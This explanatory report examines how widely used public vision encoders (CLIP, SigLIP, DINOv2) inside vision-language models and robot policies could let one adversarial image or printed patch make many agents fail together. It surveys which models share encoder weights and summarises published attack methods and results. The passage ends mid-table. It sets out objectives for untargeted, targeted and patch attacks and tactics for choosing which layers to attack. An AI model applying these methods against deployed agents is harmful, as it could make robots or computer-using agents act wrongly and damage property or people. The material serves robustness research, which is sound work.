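# Shared Vision Encoders as a Common Point of Failure for AI Agents

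## What is a shared vision encoder, and what counts as a common failure?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into feature vectors, lists of numbers that the rest of an AI model can use. Training a good one takes hundreds of millions of images and a lot of computing, so many developers download one that a large laboratory has trained and build it into a larger system. One such system is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images. Another is a vision-language-action policy (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Many of these systems now use one of a few public encoders, chiefly CLIP from OpenAI, SigLIP from Google and DINOv2 from Meta. Computer-security writers call this kind of reliance on one component a monoculture.

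An attacker can make a neural network err badly with a small, carefully chosen change to an image. If many agents process images through the same network, one altered image might make all of them err. Reliability engineers call it a common-mode or common-cause failure when several systems fail at once from a shared cause.

### The path of one image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, the design that most of the encoders discussed here use. A Vision Transformer cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches P pixels a side, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches when P is 14. Each 14-pixel patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get one vector, then adds a second vector that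 encodes the patch's position.

The sequence of vectors then passes through a stack of layers, 24 in the "Large" size. Each layer contains a self-attention step, which can update each vector with information from every other position. A sticker that covers a few squares can therefore alter the vectors for the whole scene.

After the encoder comes the projector, a small network that maps the feature vectors into the input space of a language model. LLaVA, an early open VLM, has about the simplest projector possible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined a CLIP encoder g to the chat model Vicuna through a single matrix W:

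$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here X_v is the image, Z_v the encoder's features and H_v a sequence of "visual tokens", each the same length as Vicuna's word vectors. Vicuna processes these tokens together with the user's question and writes an answer. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained W and Vicuna together on instruction data. They kept the encoder frozen throughout, so its weights never changed. The later LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer projector from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study of training data, fine-tunes this model and also leaves the CLIP encoder frozen. A LLaVA model built this way contains an exact copy of the publicly available CLIP encoder.

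PaliGemma, a Google VLM, uses the same design with different parts (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, *PaliGemma*, 2024). A single linear layer, the projector, connects a public SigLIP checkpoint (a saved set of weights) with about 400 million parameters to the language model Gemma-2B. A 224-pixel image becomes 256 tokens, and an 896-pixel image becomes 4,096. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) keeps this arrangement but replaces the language model.

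PaliGemma's encoder starts as the public SigLIP but changes during training, though it probably stays close to the original. Beyer and colleagues trained the whole model on a billion examples, rather than freezing the encoder, because captioning and similar tasks can teach an encoder about spatial relations that CLIP-style training tends to miss. They also raised the encoder's learning rate slowly at the start so that the untrained connection to the language model would not damage the encoder.

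A robot needs one more stage, which produces its actions. The company Physical Intelligence built its policy π0 on PaliGemma, so PaliGemma is the ancestor model and π0 is a downstream model. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that receives two or three camera images, a command in words and the robot's joint angles. The images and the command go through the PaliGemma backbone. A new component of 300 million parameters, the action expert, attends to the backbone's internal states and produces the next 50 actions together by refining random noise in ten steps, a technique known as flow matching. Most of the robots carry out 25 of those actions, half a second of movement, before the policy processes new images. A single misread view can therefore spoil half a second of movement, and a sticker that stays in view can spoil the next half-second too. π0's successor, described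 in *π0.5* (2025), also uses PaliGemma as its backbone.

These two chains, CLIP to LLaVA and SigLIP to PaliGemma to π0, differ in how much they change the public encoder. An attack developed on the public encoder would run against an identical network in LLaVA but a retrained version in PaliGemma.

### How CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 learn

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. In a batch of N pairs, training pulls the vectors of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairings apart. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each batch has about a billion false pairings.

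SigLIP, introduced by Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, keeps this arrangement but changes the scoring rule. CLIP ranks each caption against all the others in the batch, while SigLIP scores each image-text pair separately on whether the two belong together, yes or no.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on images alone. A "student" network learned from 142 million curated images to match the output of a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, and the student must also predict the teacher's features for squares hidden from it. The smaller DINOv2 models learned from the largest one, so they are related to it but have different weights.

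None of these three objectives rewards resistance to deliberately altered images.

### What an attacker tries to do

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to see, that an attacker chooses in order to make a model err. The basic problem, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats as the starting point for defence, is to make the model's loss as large as possible while keeping the change small:

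$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here f is the model, x is the image, y is the right answer and δ is the perturbation. The loss L measures how wrong the output is. The condition under the "max" means that δ can change each colour value of a pixel by at most ε.

Someone who attacks an encoder may not know what task the downstream model performs, and then there is no y to use. The attacker can instead push the features of the altered image away from those of the original:

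$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d\big(g(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big)$$

where g is the encoder and d a measure of distance. This objective needs no label, language model or robot, which is why a public encoder makes a convenient target. Anything downstream that relies on the features receives bad input. Whether it then makes a bad decision is less certain, since a large shift in the features may leave the information that a particular task needs intact.

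An attack that only pushes features away from their normal values is untargeted, because any error counts as success. A targeted attack aims at an outcome the attacker chose, such as making a computer-using agent click a particular button. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve through an encoder alone. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) explains that controlling the outcome normally requires labels from the downstream task, which the attacker knows nothing about. It also argues that untargeted attacks often have little practical impact. That seems too dismissive for robots, because an untargeted error can still make a robot arm break something.

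Changing pixels directly requires access to the image file or the video stream. For a physical camera the attacker needs an adversarial patch, a visible region that can be printed and stuck to a surface. (The word collides with the "image patches" of a Vision Transformer, which are just the squares of any picture.) Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the patched image as

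$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\delta$$

The mask M equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the patch δ replaces the original pixels instead of adding to them. The limit is now on the patch's area, and the pixels inside it can be any colour.

A patch also does harm by hiding part of the scene. Researchers measure this harm with a random-patch control, which is a patch of random noise of the same size. Only harm beyond what the control causes is evidence for the attack. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the open robot policy OpenVLA on simulated tasks, with patches covering 5% of the image. Random noise alone cut its average success rate from about 69% to 49%.

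A perturbation is universal if it works on many different images. A printed patch has to be universal because a robot's view changes as it moves. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) uses "universality" more broadly, to mean success against any downstream model that contains the encoder, but success on another model is more usually called transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the perturbation on a surrogate model they can inspect and hopes it also works on the victim model. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the victim's weights and black-box otherwise.

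Public encoders blur the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. The attack of Xu and colleagues needs the weights of the victim's encoder but not those of its language model, and when the encoder is a frozen public one, an attacker can download those weights. Pang and colleagues optimise their patch entirely on the public VLM from which the robot policy descends, so their attack is white-box with respect to that VLM but black-box with respect to the policy.

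### Four conditions for a common failure

The claim that a shared encoder lets one image bring down many agents holds only if four separate things are true.

For an encoder to count as shared, the agents must use the same weights, not just encoders with the same name. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) keeps SigLIP's architecture so that users can easily swap in the new weights, but those weights come from a new training run with extra objectives. Two products that both list "SigLIP" as a component may therefore contain quite different networks. Fine-tuning creates an intermediate case, in which two agents' encoders start from the same weights but neither keeps them unchanged.

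The attack must also survive downstream training. In the threat model of *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, the attacker aims to create adversarial examples that damage any downstream model, even after fine-tuning and the addition of defences. This is an attacker's goal in work on image classification, not a general finding about agents. Pang and colleagues report more mixed results. Their patches substantially degraded some robot policies, but the effect nearly vanished where fine-tuning had rewritten the inherited representation or where the action head smoothed out the disturbance over repeated steps.

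The altered image must then reach the deployed agents in a form that still works. PaliGemma resizes every image to a fixed square, while the LLaVA set-up in *OnceSelect* pads images to a square, so the two encoders receive different pixels from the same file. For robots, the image also varies with viewing angle and lighting, and some robots have a second camera. Pang and colleagues made separate patches for the two camera views of π0.5 rather than one patch for both. The number of agents exposed also depends on where the image appears. Thousands of browsing agents might load one web image within an hour, whereas a sticker on a warehouse shelf affects only the robots that pass it.

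Finally, the agents must fail together, on the same input or the same occasion. Published attack results seldom address this. Suppose a patch makes agents A and B each fail on half of the same set of tasks. The share of tasks on which both fail could be anything from zero to 50%, and would be 25% if the failures were unrelated. An operator who keeps B as a backup for A needs to know that share, which can't be calculated from the two separate failure rates.

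Transfer alone does not establish common-mode failure. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a transferable patch using an average over the target policies, which cannot show whether those policies fail on the same tasks or on different ones. Pang and colleagues report a separate success rate for each model, which has the same limitation. Transfer also does not prove that shared weights cause the failures, since attacks can exploit features that separately trained networks have in common.

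Counting joint failures doesn't establish what caused them. Two agents may fail on the same task simply because it is hard, and only a comparison with agents built on other encoders can separate that from the effect of sharing an encoder. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for ordinary errors in *Different Models, Shared Failures*. They trained small read-out layers on 11 frozen public encoders for five tasks that involved outlining a structure in a medical image, then measured how strongly different models' scores correlated across cases. The average correlation ranged across tasks from 0.87 to 0.96 for models on the same checkpoint or on two sibling DINOv2 encoders, and from 0.23 to 0.68 for all other pairs. The gap remained after they adjusted for case difficulty.

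Those models were not under attack, so the figures give a reason to expect joint failures under attack but do not measure them. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders, the gap between the two groups narrowed, but in some cases models with different encoders became more alike in their errors, so more training may not make agents independent.

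## Which current agents use the same vision encoder, and do they share its weights?

Many current agents use encoders with the same name, but far fewer use the same weights. LLaVA and some other VLMs contain exact copies of a public encoder. For most of the robot policies described here, developers started with a public encoder and trained it further, so even policies that started from the same encoder now have different weights.

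### Why two "SigLIP" models can differ

SigLIP is a family of networks. *Vision Encoders in Vision-Language Models*, a survey from Jina AI (Xiao, 2025), lists the encoders of 64 VLMs and places 17 of them under SigLIP. One of these, DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, uses the "Large" size, with 303 million parameters, so it can't have the same encoder weights as the thirteen that use the "SO400M" size, with about 400 million. Two of the thirteen, Qwen3-VL and Jina-VLM, use the separately trained SigLIP 2, which has different checkpoints for images of 256, 384 and 512 pixels.

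Later training adds more versions of an encoder. PaliGemma's main training run altered its SigLIP encoder. Beyer and colleagues then trained a 448-pixel model on 50 million more examples, and an 896-pixel model on another 10 million. The three PaliGemma checkpoints therefore hold three versions of the encoder, all different from the original SigLIP. The recipe they recommend for adapting PaliGemma to a new task also updates the encoder by default, so each adapted model usually adds another version.

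Two models can have the same architecture but different weights, as an experiment with π0 shows. π0 cannot write text because its developers disconnected the part of PaliGemma that generates it. To get text out of π0, *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) copied its backbone weights into the public 224-pixel PaliGemma checkpoint. The weights fitted because the two backbones have the same structure. Anyone comparing only model names and layer sizes would mistake the result for the original PaliGemma. Outsiders can confirm that two models share an encoder only by comparing their weights, which requires both sets to be public.

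### What robot developers did to their encoders

The line of models that led to OpenVLA begins with *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024), which passed each image through two frozen encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and joined their feature vectors for every square of the image. Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues left both encoders frozen because fine-tuning the CLIP encoder in an earlier test, on a copy of LLaVA-1.5, had significantly lowered performance, especially on tasks that involve locating objects.

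*OpenVLA* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for robots. It describes training all of Prismatic-7B, including both encoders, on 970,000 robot episodes, with 27 passes through the data. It calls updating the encoders "crucial" and suggests that the original features may have lacked fine spatial detail. Prismatic-7B and OpenVLA therefore list the same two encoders but have different weights. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness study of robot policies, traces UniVLA to Prismatic-7B as well. *UniVLA* (2025) describes a second use of DINOv2, which is to derive "latent actions" from its features of video frames. These compact codes for what changed between frames then serve as training targets for the policy.

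Physical Intelligence also kept training the PaliGemma backbone of its two policies, π0 and π0.5. Black and colleagues trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. For π0.5, the company blocked the action expert's training signal from reaching the VLM, a technique called knowledge insulation. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the VLM's weights still change, because it learns from image-and-text tasks and from predicting action tokens (movements written as discrete symbols).

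NVIDIA's humanoid-robot model GR00T N1 gets its encoder from a VLM called Eagle-2, whose developers started from SigLIP 2. According to *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA froze the language part during robot training and fine-tuned the rest, the reverse of LLaVA's approach. In the next version, N1.5, the VLM is Eagle 2.5 and is apparently frozen, though the source for this is *Predict before you read*, an online course text, which is less reliable than NVIDIA itself. *STAR* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies, cites two later versions, N1.6 and N1.7.

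*SmolVLA* (2025) describes a small open policy that takes its encoder from the VLM SmolVLM-2, which uses SigLIP. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) notes that SmolVLA keeps this encoder frozen during robot training, but that encoders of this kind have already learned from visual question answering during their VLM's training. SmolVLA policies trained this way should therefore have exactly the same encoder weights as SmolVLM-2, but probably not the same weights as Google's original SigLIP.

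| Model | Encoder and input size in pixels | Treatment in training | Same weights as the public encoder? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 | Frozen | Yes | Xiao |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 | Frozen | Yes | Karamcheti and colleagues |
| Prismatic-7B (224-pixel version) | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and SigLIP SO400M/14, 224 | Frozen | Yes, both | Karamcheti and colleagues; OpenVLA model card |
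| OpenVLA | The same pair, 224 | Fine-tuned | No | *OpenVLA* |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B's pair | Unclear | Unclear | *LIBERO-Plus* |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP SO400M; 224, 448 or 896 | Fine-tuned | No | Beyer and colleagues |
| π0 | PaliGemma's SigLIP, 224 | VLM fine-tuned | No | Black and colleagues |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma's SigLIP | VLM fine-tuned, but not by the action expert | No | Hancock and colleagues |
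| GR00T N1 | SigLIP 2 from Eagle-2, 224 | Fine-tuned | No | *GR00T N1* |
| GR00T N1.5 | Eagle 2.5's encoder | Reportedly frozen | Unclear; same as Eagle 2.5 | *Predict before you read* |
| SmolVLA | SigLIP from SmolVLM-2 | Frozen in robot training | Probably not; same as SmolVLM-2 | *Towards VLA-Dreamer* |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Alibaba's own, 675 million parameters, native image size | Developed in-house | Own encoder | Xiao |
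| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2 SO400M | Unclear | Unclear | Xiao |
| InternVL 3.5 | InternViT, 300 million to 6 billion parameters | Developed in-house | Own encoder | Xiao |
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP SO400M, up to 896 | Unclear | Unclear | Xiao |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT, 400 million parameters | Listed as custom | Unclear | Xiao |

The last five rows are less certain because they rest on one survey, whose coverage ends in December 2025 and which is inconsistent about Gemma 3, listing its encoder as SigLIP in a table but SigLIP 2 in the text. The Qwen rows also show that a product line can change encoders. The first Qwen-VL started from a public OpenCLIP network with 1.9 billion parameters, the next two generations used Alibaba's own encoder, and Qwen3-VL returned to a public encoder family.

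### What freezing costs a robot

Robot developers would be more likely to leave a public encoder unchanged if doing so barely reduced performance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulation in *VLM4VLA*. They turned general VLMs into robot policies by adding less than 1% new parameters. The main addition is a learnable token placed after the image and the instruction, and a small network converts the VLM's final output for that token into a short sequence of actions. They trained each policy on the same robot data with the encoder either trainable or frozen.

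| Starting VLM | Calvin, encoder trained | Calvin, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, encoder trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 3.506 | 0.495 | 55.25% | 13.25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.856 | 2.855 | 48.00% | 23.95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.057 | 2.823 | 46.75% | 25.50% |

The Calvin score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, over 1,000 sequences. The SimplerEnv score is the success rate over four scenes with 24 trials each. With so few trials, differences of a few points mean little, but these drops are much larger.

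Having fewer trainable parameters does not explain the loss. With its encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion parameters to train, but it did worse than the smaller model with all 3.8 billion of its parameters trained. Freezing the word embeddings instead of the encoder made little difference.

A more serious objection is that the encoder may need training only to adapt to computer graphics, since VLMs have seen few simulated images. To test this, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real camera images. With the encoder frozen throughout, this extra stage raised success on SimplerEnv only from 27.6% to 28.0%. Training the encoder during the extra stage and freezing it afterwards raised success to 45.7%, and training it in both stages raised it to 59.4%. They conclude that controlling a robot arm requires visual features that a model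 does not learn from describing pictures.

On a real Franka arm, the OpenVLA team found that freezing the vision encoder while fine-tuning the model for new tasks reduced success from 69.7% to 47.0%. The test used a version of OpenVLA with SigLIP as its only vision encoder and ran 33 trials per method. LoRA, which trains small additions to a network's layers, reached 68.2% while training 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. The team applied LoRA to every linear layer, so this method also changes the encoder. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss for a policy with only 49 million parameters. Freezing its small DINOv2 encoder lowered success in simulation by 19.8 points from 97.0%, to about the same level as a policy whose encoder started from random weights and learned only from robot data (78.1%).

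Developers of robot policies therefore have a strong reason to change the encoder, although whether an attack still works after the change is a separate question. Hancock and colleagues give them another reason to keep training the whole VLM. In simulated driving, a model based on Qwen3-VL-2B travelled about 17% further along its routes when the action expert's training signal could reach the VLM. The gain was 40% when the VLM had no action tokens to learn from.

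Robots could still end up with identical encoder weights if one team adapts an encoder to robot control and others then freeze it. The 45.7% result suggests that this works moderately well. For example, *Towards VLA-Dreamer* describes looking for a policy whose training had already updated the encoder, such as OpenVLA, and then freezing the encoder while fine-tuning for the project's own robot.

### How concentrated is the field?

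By a rough count, 12 of the 64 models in Xiao's list fall under CLIP and 17 under SigLIP, which is 45% together. The share with identical encoder weights must be lower, because three of the CLIP models use the larger ViT-H/14 network and some developers retrained their encoders. The count also leaves out models that combine encoders, such as Cambrian-1, which contains CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a fourth network.

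The mix of encoders is changing quickly. Of the 21 models that Xiao dates to 2025, none uses OpenAI's CLIP and eight use SigLIP or SigLIP 2. Xiao also writes that CLIP variants "still dominate production systems today". That may be true of older products, but it can't be confirmed from a list that counts an obscure research model the same as one with millions of users. Download counts would measure use better, though a single download may serve one hobbyist or a large company's customers.

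The vision encoders in closed models are mostly unknown. None of the 64 models on the list is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the list cannot show whether the most widely used agents share an encoder with the open ones. Google did describe the encoder of some earlier models. According to Beyer and colleagues, PaLI-X and PaLM-E used a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 55 times the size of SigLIP SO400M. A network that large cannot share weights with SigLIP, but this does not show which encoder Google uses now.

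### Moves away from public encoders

Xiao's list classes the encoders of ten of the 21 models from 2025 as custom or proprietary, but several are less independent than that label suggests. Zhipu AI started the encoders of two GLM models from Apple's AIMv2, Xiaomi based MiMo-VL's encoder on Qwen2.5-VL's, and StepFun used EVA-CLIP. MiniMax, however, trained its own from scratch on 694 million captioned images. Other companies can also adopt an in-house encoder, as NVIDIA did with InternViT for its NVLM models.

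Some VLMs have no separate pretrained encoder. Adept's Fuyu-8B feeds squares of the image into the language model through a single linear layer. Chameleon and Emu3 use another learned network to turn images into discrete codes, so they avoid CLIP and SigLIP but still depend on a visual component that others could reuse. Only six of Xiao's 64 models belong to this group.

For robots, the larger change may come from policies built on video generators, which learn to predict future frames as well as actions. Chen and colleagues list published results for several. Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM-Joint both reach 98.5% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which π0.5 scores 96.9%. The gap is much wider on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, where Motus succeeds on 88.7% of trials in the standard setting and π0.5 on 43.0%. Fast-WAM-Joint uses a video model in place of a vision-language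 module, but Motus has both.

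## Why would an attack on an encoder survive in models fine-tuned from it?

An attack on a public encoder works by changing the encoder's features, so it carries over to a downstream model only if that model's features are still similar to the original's. A frozen encoder produces the same features as the original. Fine-tuning changes them, and whether the attack still works depends on how much they change. Most measurements of this come from image classifiers, which are much simpler than robots or computer-using agents.

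### A frozen encoder passes on the same damage

A downstream model computes h(g(x)), where g is the encoder and h is everything after it, such as a projector and a language model. If two models contain the same frozen g and resize images in the same way, an altered image x̃ gives both exactly the same features, g(x̃), so any difference in their behaviour must come from h.

The same attack on an encoder can affect two models that use it very differently. Suppose an encoder has only two features, and an attack raises the first by 10 and leaves the second alone. If a classifier's score is 0.3 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second, its score rises by 3. If another classifier uses only the second feature, its score doesn't change. Real encoders produce far more features, but a model that names objects and a model that locates them may still depend on different ones.

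An attacker who doesn't know how a fine-tuned model will use the encoder's features can make one image imitate another. Let h be the part of the model that takes those features as input. If the features of an altered dog photograph exactly match those of a truck photograph, h produces the same output for both. This is true of every possible h, including one that nobody has trained yet. An exact match is unrealistic, but a close one is usually enough unless h reacts sharply to small differences in its input.

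### From the public encoder to a fine-tuned copy

Lu and colleagues, who optimise a patch on one robot policy and use it against others, prove a condition under which a shift in the surrogate's features must carry over to the victim's. Let f_s(x) be the surrogate's features for image x, taken after the projector, and f_v(x) the victim's. The proof assumes that the victim's features are a linear map of the surrogate's plus a residual:

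$$f_v(x) = f_s(x)\,A + e(x)$$

A is a fixed matrix, and e(x) is whatever the linear map misses. Now take an image x and its altered version x̃. Let Δ_s be the change in the surrogate's features, f_s(x̃) − f_s(x), and Δ_v the same change for the victim. Subtracting the equation for x from the equation for x̃ gives

$$\Delta_v = \Delta_s A + \big[e(\tilde x) - e(x)\big]$$

The matrix A may shrink Δ_s, but the result is never shorter than σ_min(A) times the original length, where σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A. The residual may cancel some of what remains. If the residual changes by at most r between the two images, it can remove at most r from the length. Therefore

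$$\|\Delta_v\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta_s\| - r$$

Suppose the attacker shifts the surrogate's features by 10 and r is 0.5. If σ_min is 0.2, the victim's features must shift by at least 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5. If σ_min is 0.01, the formula gives −0.4, which guarantees nothing because a length is never negative. The attacker would then need to shift the surrogate's features by more than 50 to guarantee any effect. With a frozen encoder, A changes nothing (σ_min = 1) and there is no residual, so the victim's features also shift by 10.

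### How well the linear assumption holds

Lu and colleagues support the assumption with two measurements on pairs of policies. A linear regression from surrogate features to victim features explained about 65% of the variance (R² ≈ 0.654). Canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in the two feature spaces that vary together, gave correlations close to 1 for the best-matched directions. They conclude that the policies share a low-dimensional subspace, with some residual that a single linear map does not capture.

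Neither measurement gives the two numbers that the bound needs. With an R² of 0.654, about 35% of the variance is in the residual. If the victim's features typically lie 10 units from their average, the residual is typically about 5.9 units long (10 × √0.346). Much of the residual may be the same for an image and its altered version, and that part cancels. But in the example with σ_min = 0.2, a change of 2 units in the residual would remove the guarantee. R² also averages over images, but r has to cover the worst case. An attacker chooses a patch to produce unusual features, so a linear map that fits ordinary images well may fit patched ones badly.

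The correlations are equally weak evidence about σ_min. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so two directions can be perfectly correlated even if the victim's features vary a hundred times less than the surrogate's. The highest correlations also describe the best-matched directions, while σ_min depends on the worst-matched. If the policies share only a low-dimensional subspace, the surrogate may have directions with no counterpart in the victim. A linear map can send those directions to zero, which makes σ_min zero. Lu and colleagues do state that their conclusion requires σ_min not to be small and the residual to be modest.

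However, the bound describes the attacker's worst case, so an attack can succeed even without a guarantee. Suppose A keeps one direction at full length and shrinks another a hundredfold. A shift of 10 then reaches the victim as 10 along the first direction but as 0.1 along the second. An attacker who pushes along directions that A preserves well will do far better than the bound. One of Lu and colleagues' tests offers some evidence that direction matters. Removing the part of their objective that mainly controls the direction of the shift weakened the patch more than removing the part that controls its size. Average task success under attack rose from 61.5% to 70.75% in the first case and to 64% in the second.

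The bound also covers only the features and not the victim's answers, so the actual failure rate has to come from experiments.

### One pattern for many classifiers

Researchers have attacked models built by transfer learning (adapting a public model to a new task) since at least 2018, when Wang and colleagues presented such attacks at the USENIX Security conference. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) proposes an early form of the linear idea, that each output of a fine-tuned classifier may be a weighted sum of the pretrained classifier's outputs. A perturbation made for the pretrained classifier would then probably mislead the fine-tuned one.

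Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, instead compared a network's weights before and after fine-tuning and found that the lowest layers changed least. They attribute this to those layers detecting edges and textures, which matter in almost any photograph. They therefore made a universal perturbation that increases the activity of the lowest layers and hides the useful signal. Making it required the public model and its pretraining images, but no knowledge of the downstream task.

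Ban and Dong then added the perturbation to images from ten classification datasets, each with its own fine-tuned model. The average error rate was 72.2% for one convolutional network and 77.8% for another. A Vision Transformer pretrained with MAE, a method that teaches a network to fill in hidden squares of an image, had an average error rate of 95.3%. These figures, which Ban and Dong call attack success rates, include mistakes the models would have made anyway. But random guessing would be wrong about 96% of the time on average across these datasets, so the transformer did hardly better than chance.

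*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, an attack that needs neither the pretraining data nor the downstream data. It trains a generator, a network that produces one perturbation or patch for all images, to move features away from their normal values and change fine texture. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 14 encoders, each trained by a different method, and on classifiers for four datasets. A patch covering 3% of the image, placed in a corner, had an average success rate above 90%.

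Hiding the corner of the picture can't explain that result, because an older patch attack under the same conditions reached 35% to 79% on six of the encoders, while AdvEncoder's patch reached 82% to 91%. The attack also remained effective after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of one encoder for each of the four datasets. However, all 14 encoders were ResNet-18 networks with about 11 million parameters, while the CLIP encoder in LLaVA has about 300 million and a different architecture.

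### Changes tailored to each image

An attacker who can alter every image separately, which a printed patch does not allow, has more freedom.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, designed an attack of this kind for Vision Transformers. The attack compares a layer's vectors, or tokens, for the original image with those for the altered one and tries to make them point in different directions. Its measure for layer k is the average cosine similarity over all T tokens:

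$$S_k(x,\tilde x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\; f^k(\tilde x)_t\big)$$

A value of 1 means that no token has changed direction. Zheng and colleagues found that the lower this value was on the public model, the more often the altered image fooled the fine-tuned model. An attacker can therefore estimate how likely an attack is to succeed without access to the fine-tuned model.

The attack starts with the first layer. If the similarity there stays too high, it searches the middle and upper layers for those where the similarity falls furthest and attacks them together. The search is useful because the most vulnerable layers depend on how the encoder was pretrained. In 12-layer networks, they were layers 1 to 3 after MAE, layers 7 to 9 after DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), and layers 11 and 12 after AugReg, a method that uses labelled images.

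This limits how widely Ban and Dong's advice to attack the lowest layers applies. When Zheng and colleagues applied the older perturbation to fully fine-tuned models, the average error rate was 94.7% for MAE but only 34.4% for AugReg and 23.0% for DINO. The new attack produced an average error rate of 93.1% across all three pretraining methods and the same ten datasets Ban and Dong used.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked two other models fine-tuned from the MAE encoder, both of which do more than name an object. The attacks harmed both, though not equally. The score of the model that labels every pixel of a scene fell from 48.1 to 15.5. The score of the model that finds and outlines objects fell from 51.5 to 35.6, a loss of less than a third. The attack on the second model altered only one region of each image, which may explain some of the difference.

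Larger networks seem to resist the attack better. Over four datasets, its average success rate was 93.1% for a small Vision Transformer, 88.3% for the "Base" size and 75.3% for "Large", the size of the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. The trend is uncertain because the figure for "Base" disagrees with the paper's main results, which give about 95% for the same pretraining method and datasets.

In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, the attacker picks a "threat image" and trains a generator to add a small amount of noise to any input, so that the public encoder gives the altered input nearly the same features as the threat image. The attacker needs some images of their own, but no labels and no knowledge of the downstream task.

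The main victims were classifiers built on ten frozen ResNet-18 encoders. The experiments covered nine combinations of the attacker's images and the victim's dataset. On average, a victim gave the altered image the same label as the threat image about 92% of the time. The average was only 61% when the attacker trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the victim classified animals from another dataset. Against one encoder in that combination, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. The attack also worked on a CLIP encoder, where it succeeded more than 97% of the time in eight of the nine combinations and 68% of the time in the other.

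"Targeted" here means only that the attacker makes the victim treat two images alike. The attacker may not know how the victim will label them. For example, some threat images showed an elephant or a spider, but the victims sorted photographs into CIFAR-10's classes, which include neither. The attack counted as successful if the victim gave both images the same label, whatever it was. To get a particular label, an attacker would have to guess that the victim uses it and choose a threat image that fits it.

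In a further test, users fine-tuned six of the encoders together with their classifiers on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. The attack's success rate for each encoder, averaged over the attacker's three datasets, was still between 84% and 100%. The rate fell most for ReSSL when the attacker had trained on CIFAR-10, from 98.9% with the encoder frozen to 70.7% after fine-tuning. These results may overstate the attack's success, because the six encoders did not include W-MSE and MoCo v3, the two that had resisted it best on STL-10 when frozen.

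The attack also worked, though less reliably, without shared weights. When the attacker trained the generator on one encoder and used it against eight others, the average success rate was between 56% and 81%, depending on which encoder the attacker trained it on. However, all the encoders had the same architecture and had learned from the same CIFAR-10 images.

### Does more fine-tuning give more protection?

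Developers can adapt an encoder to different degrees. In linear probing, they freeze it and train only a final linear layer. Light methods, such as LoRA and the similar AdaptFormer, train only a small number of added weights. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Zheng and colleagues compared light methods with full fine-tuning under both their own attack and Ban and Dong's. The table gives the error rate under attack, in per cent, averaged over ten datasets.

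| Attack | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | AugReg | 96.44 | 95.78 | 95.15 |
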